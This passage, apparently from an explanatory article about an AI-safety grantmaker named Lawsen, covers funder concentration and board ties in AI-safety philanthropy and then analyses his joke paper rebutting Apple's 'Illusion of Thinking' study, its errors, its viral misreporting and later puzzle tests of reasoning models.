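80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists Lawsen as one of five directors but gives no date for his appointment. A charity's board normally appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy and spending. Lawsen's employer has been a major funder of 80,000 Hours, so he helps govern an organisation that depends partly on his colleagues' grant decisions. The usual safeguard is for someone in this position to take no part in either organisation's decisions about the grant.

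The other four directors come from the same small field. Anna Weldon used to run internal operations at Coefficient Giving, and Emma Abele was chief executive of METR. Josh Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study of disagreement over AI risk that Lawsen joined. Konstantin Sietzy works at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The directors know the field well, but several have worked for Coefficient Giving or led organisations that deal with it.

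A dominant funder can shape a field without giving orders, because researchers may choose projects they expect it to like and critics may keep quiet. Catherine wrote that after she became a grantmaker, a seemingly friendly walk could turn out to be a pitch, and people suddenly had reasons to care what she thought of their work. Grantees can also lose funding when a donor changes its mind. In 2024 Good Ventures dropped several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected organisations for the surprise.

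In 2024 Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy aimed at reducing catastrophic AI risk probably totaled less than $200 million a year. It expected the other donors it advised to give more than $50 million that year. Coefficient Giving later reported that it had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024. These figures are slightly inconsistent, but under any interpretation one funder supplied most of the money. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

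One of the funder's responses is to bring in more donors. In a conversation with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz had always intended the research and recommendations to serve other donors too. Having more donors protects grantees if Good Ventures withdraws, but it does less to widen the range of opinion, since the same staff investigate the grants. The other donors do use their own judgement, and in 2024 they turned down most of the recommendations they received.

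The other answer concerns how staff behave. In his letter, Berger warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He wanted staff to stay willing to fund any project that was cost-effective enough, whatever its strategy, because grantees often understand their own work better. He also wanted staff to take more responsibility for whole problems and help create missing organisations, and he acknowledged that the two aims are in tension. Zabel's team faces this tension more than most, because its members often choose a project before choosing someone to run it.

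New donors may bring a different problem. Berger has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objected that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on the companies' valuations. A fall in their share prices could shrink the budgets of the people checking them, and donors who still hold the shares would have a financial reason to dislike bad news.

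## What happened when his joke paper about AI reasoning was taken seriously?

In June 2025, Lawsen, then a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy, posted a joke research paper he had produced with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4. Within days, news outlets were reporting it as a serious rebuttal of a paper from Apple.

### What Apple found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. Models may have met the questions in standard mathematics benchmarks during training, so the Apple team used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

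- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
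- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a counterpart that answers directly: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero for both.

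Two other results surprised the team. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models used fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. When the prompt included a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

### The reply's three arguments

Lawsen posted his reply on arXiv, a public server where researchers share papers, often before peer review. It listed "C. Opus", affiliated with Anthropic, as first author. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models did well when asked for a program instead of a list of moves.

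The argument about output limits has a real basis. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about 10 tokens to write, listing the moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens. Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek 64,000, so neither could have listed them all.

But accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks. To explain this, Opus and Lawsen used a formula that squares the number of moves, 5(2^N − 1)². That would make sense if a model had to write out the whole list again after every move. Apple asked for one list in the final answer and told models to include a full list whenever they explored a solution in their working, which might mean a few copies but not hundreds.

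| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list every move once, at 10 per move | Tokens by the reply's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,805 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 335 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 5.4 billion |

An eight-disk answer takes up about 4% of the 64,000 tokens. A model could write an 11-disk answer twice, once in its working and once at the end, and still have room. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18% of attempts, which would be impossible if the formula were right. Opus and Lawsen also miscalculated the limits from their own formula, which allows at most six disks in 64,000 tokens and seven in the 100,000 they gave for OpenAI's o3-mini, but they printed "7–8" and 8.

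They had a better point about models that stop early. They quoted a Tower of Hanoi answer that broke off with a note that the pattern continued but the model was stopping to avoid going on too long. An automatic grader marks this as a failure, even if the model could have finished. Shin (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal-club write-up with the same title as Apple's paper, thought this concern was legitimate but could not explain why models failed when they were given the algorithm.

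It also doesn't explain the wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks because of the concern about output limits.

Opus and Lawsen mentioned a more plausible explanation for the collapse, but only to dismiss it. If a model makes occasional mistakes at a steady rate, a long enough answer will almost always contain one, even if no move is harder than the others. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never.

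Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this idea. Models normally pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the team made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable one. It failed slightly sooner, so the random choice of tokens did not cause the failures. But a model can still make mistakes without that randomness, so a steady rate of mistakes could still explain much of the Tower of Hanoi result.

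### The impossible puzzles

Opus and Lawsen were right about River Crossing. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, and Apple had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues indirectly admitted the mistake in their revised paper, where they kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and explained that larger ones need a boat that holds four.

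The reply still overstated the case. Opus and Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but they gave no example of a model doing so. The impossible puzzles can't explain the failures on smaller, solvable ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A steady error rate per move doesn't explain that either, because the longer solution gave the model more chances to make a mistake. The Apple team suspected that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

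### Writing a program instead

For their last argument, Opus and Lawsen asked models to write a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. They didn't say how many trials they ran, and a footnote attributed the small sample to budget constraints. They said the models were the same ones Apple had tested, but Apple had tested only one of the four they named, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

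The test also did not address Apple's finding that models could not reliably carry out the steps of Tower of Hanoi, even when they had the algorithm. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is a standard exercise, so a model can reproduce one from its training data.

The Decoder reported that Lawrence Chan, of the AI testing organisation METR, made a serious version of this argument. He questioned judging language models on their own when products such as ChatGPT already let them run code. He also thought that models could be showing good judgement by writing less on the biggest puzzles, since the alternative was to work through thousands of error-prone steps.

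Shojaee and colleagues answered the point about tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a fair reason to ban tools, but a student who makes a slip at step 40 of 255 may still understand the method. VentureBeat's reporter had asked the Apple team why they had not given the same puzzles to people. Without results from people, it is hard to tell a failure of reasoning from a lapse that anyone might make in a long, dull task. Chan's question matters more for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, since in practice they have tools.

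### How the joke spread

The paper contained clues that it was a joke. The acknowledgements thank Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two AI models and everyone who had pointed out mismatched parentheses in a draft. The reference to Apple's paper gives the arXiv number of the paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1 instead.

Reporters mostly took the joke paper seriously. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal" and set out its arguments one by one, though it described the new tests as preliminary. VentureBeat introduced Lawsen as an independent AI researcher and technical writer, and reported that asking for a program had "eliminated the collapse entirely". On 16 June, Fudzilla (2025) credited the work to "a top boffin".

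Others thought that Anthropic was answering Apple, an easy mistake because the paper listed Anthropic under the first author's name. AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* attributed the paper to "the makers of Claude". Arize's *Extra Spicy Morning Paper Review*, an invitation to an online discussion, credited "someone at Anthropic". RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* made the same error in its headline, and later added a correction noting that Lawsen had dismissed the exercise as a joke but that the arguments were still the same. This was a reasonable defence of the point about River Crossing, but it left the faulty claim about output limits uncorrected.

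Lawsen explained himself within days in *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, a post on his newsletter, Speculative Decoding. According to The Decoder, he said the paper was a joke full of errors. He called the episode his "first real taste of something I'd made going properly viral" and found it "kind of scary".

Lawsen regretted that the joke was so hard to recognise. He had meant the paper as obvious satire, but a researcher in the field told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote, in a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*.

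Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, compared Lawsen's reply to the Sokal hoax in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal. Unlike Sokal, who wanted to fool the editors, Lawsen had expected readers to see the joke. Marcus complained that people were still sharing the reply as if it were convincing, and he thought Apple's conclusions were basically right. The reply's blunders aren't evidence that they were, because bad arguments against a paper don't make it stronger.

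The confusion continued after the news coverage. In November 2025, Shin's journal club discussed the reply as research from Anthropic. Shin published a write-up on the 20th and corrected it on the 26th, after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. Shin thought the satire had worked because it included real concerns about Apple's methods. A reader who checked only the River Crossing claim would have had good reason to trust the rest.

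### Later tests of the puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes new tests on Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, models gave the solution a few moves at a time, which removes most of the pressure on output length, but they still ran into trouble at around eight disks. This counts against Lawsen's joke. The River Crossing tests used only puzzles with a solution, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. That result counts against Apple and is hard to reconcile with its report of failure at three pairs, unless the choice of models or the wording of the prompts made a large difference.

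*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a slip. Qwen3-4B, a small model running without extended reasoning, attempted seven disks, which need 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, then made invalid moves for another 40 steps. At move 63 it wrote that all the disks had arrived, although it had plenty of room to continue.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the puzzle sizes at which the models Apple tested failed are a poor guide to current ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) suggests that models without tools can still struggle with long sequences of exact steps. Yiu tested twelve models on tasks that require an exact record of something that changes at every step. On one task, models scored between 17% and 42% using written reasoning alone, and between 76% and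 94% with tools. Without tools, accuracy dropped below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps.

Yiu attributes this to a limit in the models' architecture, partly because extra training on worked solutions of the ideal length added less than three percentage points. That is only weak evidence for a permanent limit, since other kinds of training might work better. The number of steps a model can manage also depends on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, where the moves follow a regular pattern.

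The results with tools support Chan's view that a model that can run code can get around the problem in practice. They don't show whether models reason in the sense Apple meant. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science as "far from settled".

### The newsletter

Speculative Decoding shares its name with a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. Reletter's directory listing for *Speculative Decoding* gives Lawsen's description of its subjects as "AI, Management, Forecasting, whatever else is on my mind."

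About two months before the joke paper, Lawsen published two posts on using AI at work. *Lean into laziness* grew out of a talk to colleagues about his day-to-day use of language models, with practical examples for jobs that don't involve coding. *NotebookLM podcasts, but good* is about a Google tool that turns a text into a podcast conversation. He likes podcasts and had expected to be its ideal audience, but the tool disappointed him.

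Lawsen wrote about management in *Four (and a half) Frames for Thinking About Ownership*, where ownership means taking responsibility for getting something done. He admitted that it was hard to write a guide to this, because so much of ownership is working things out without a guide.
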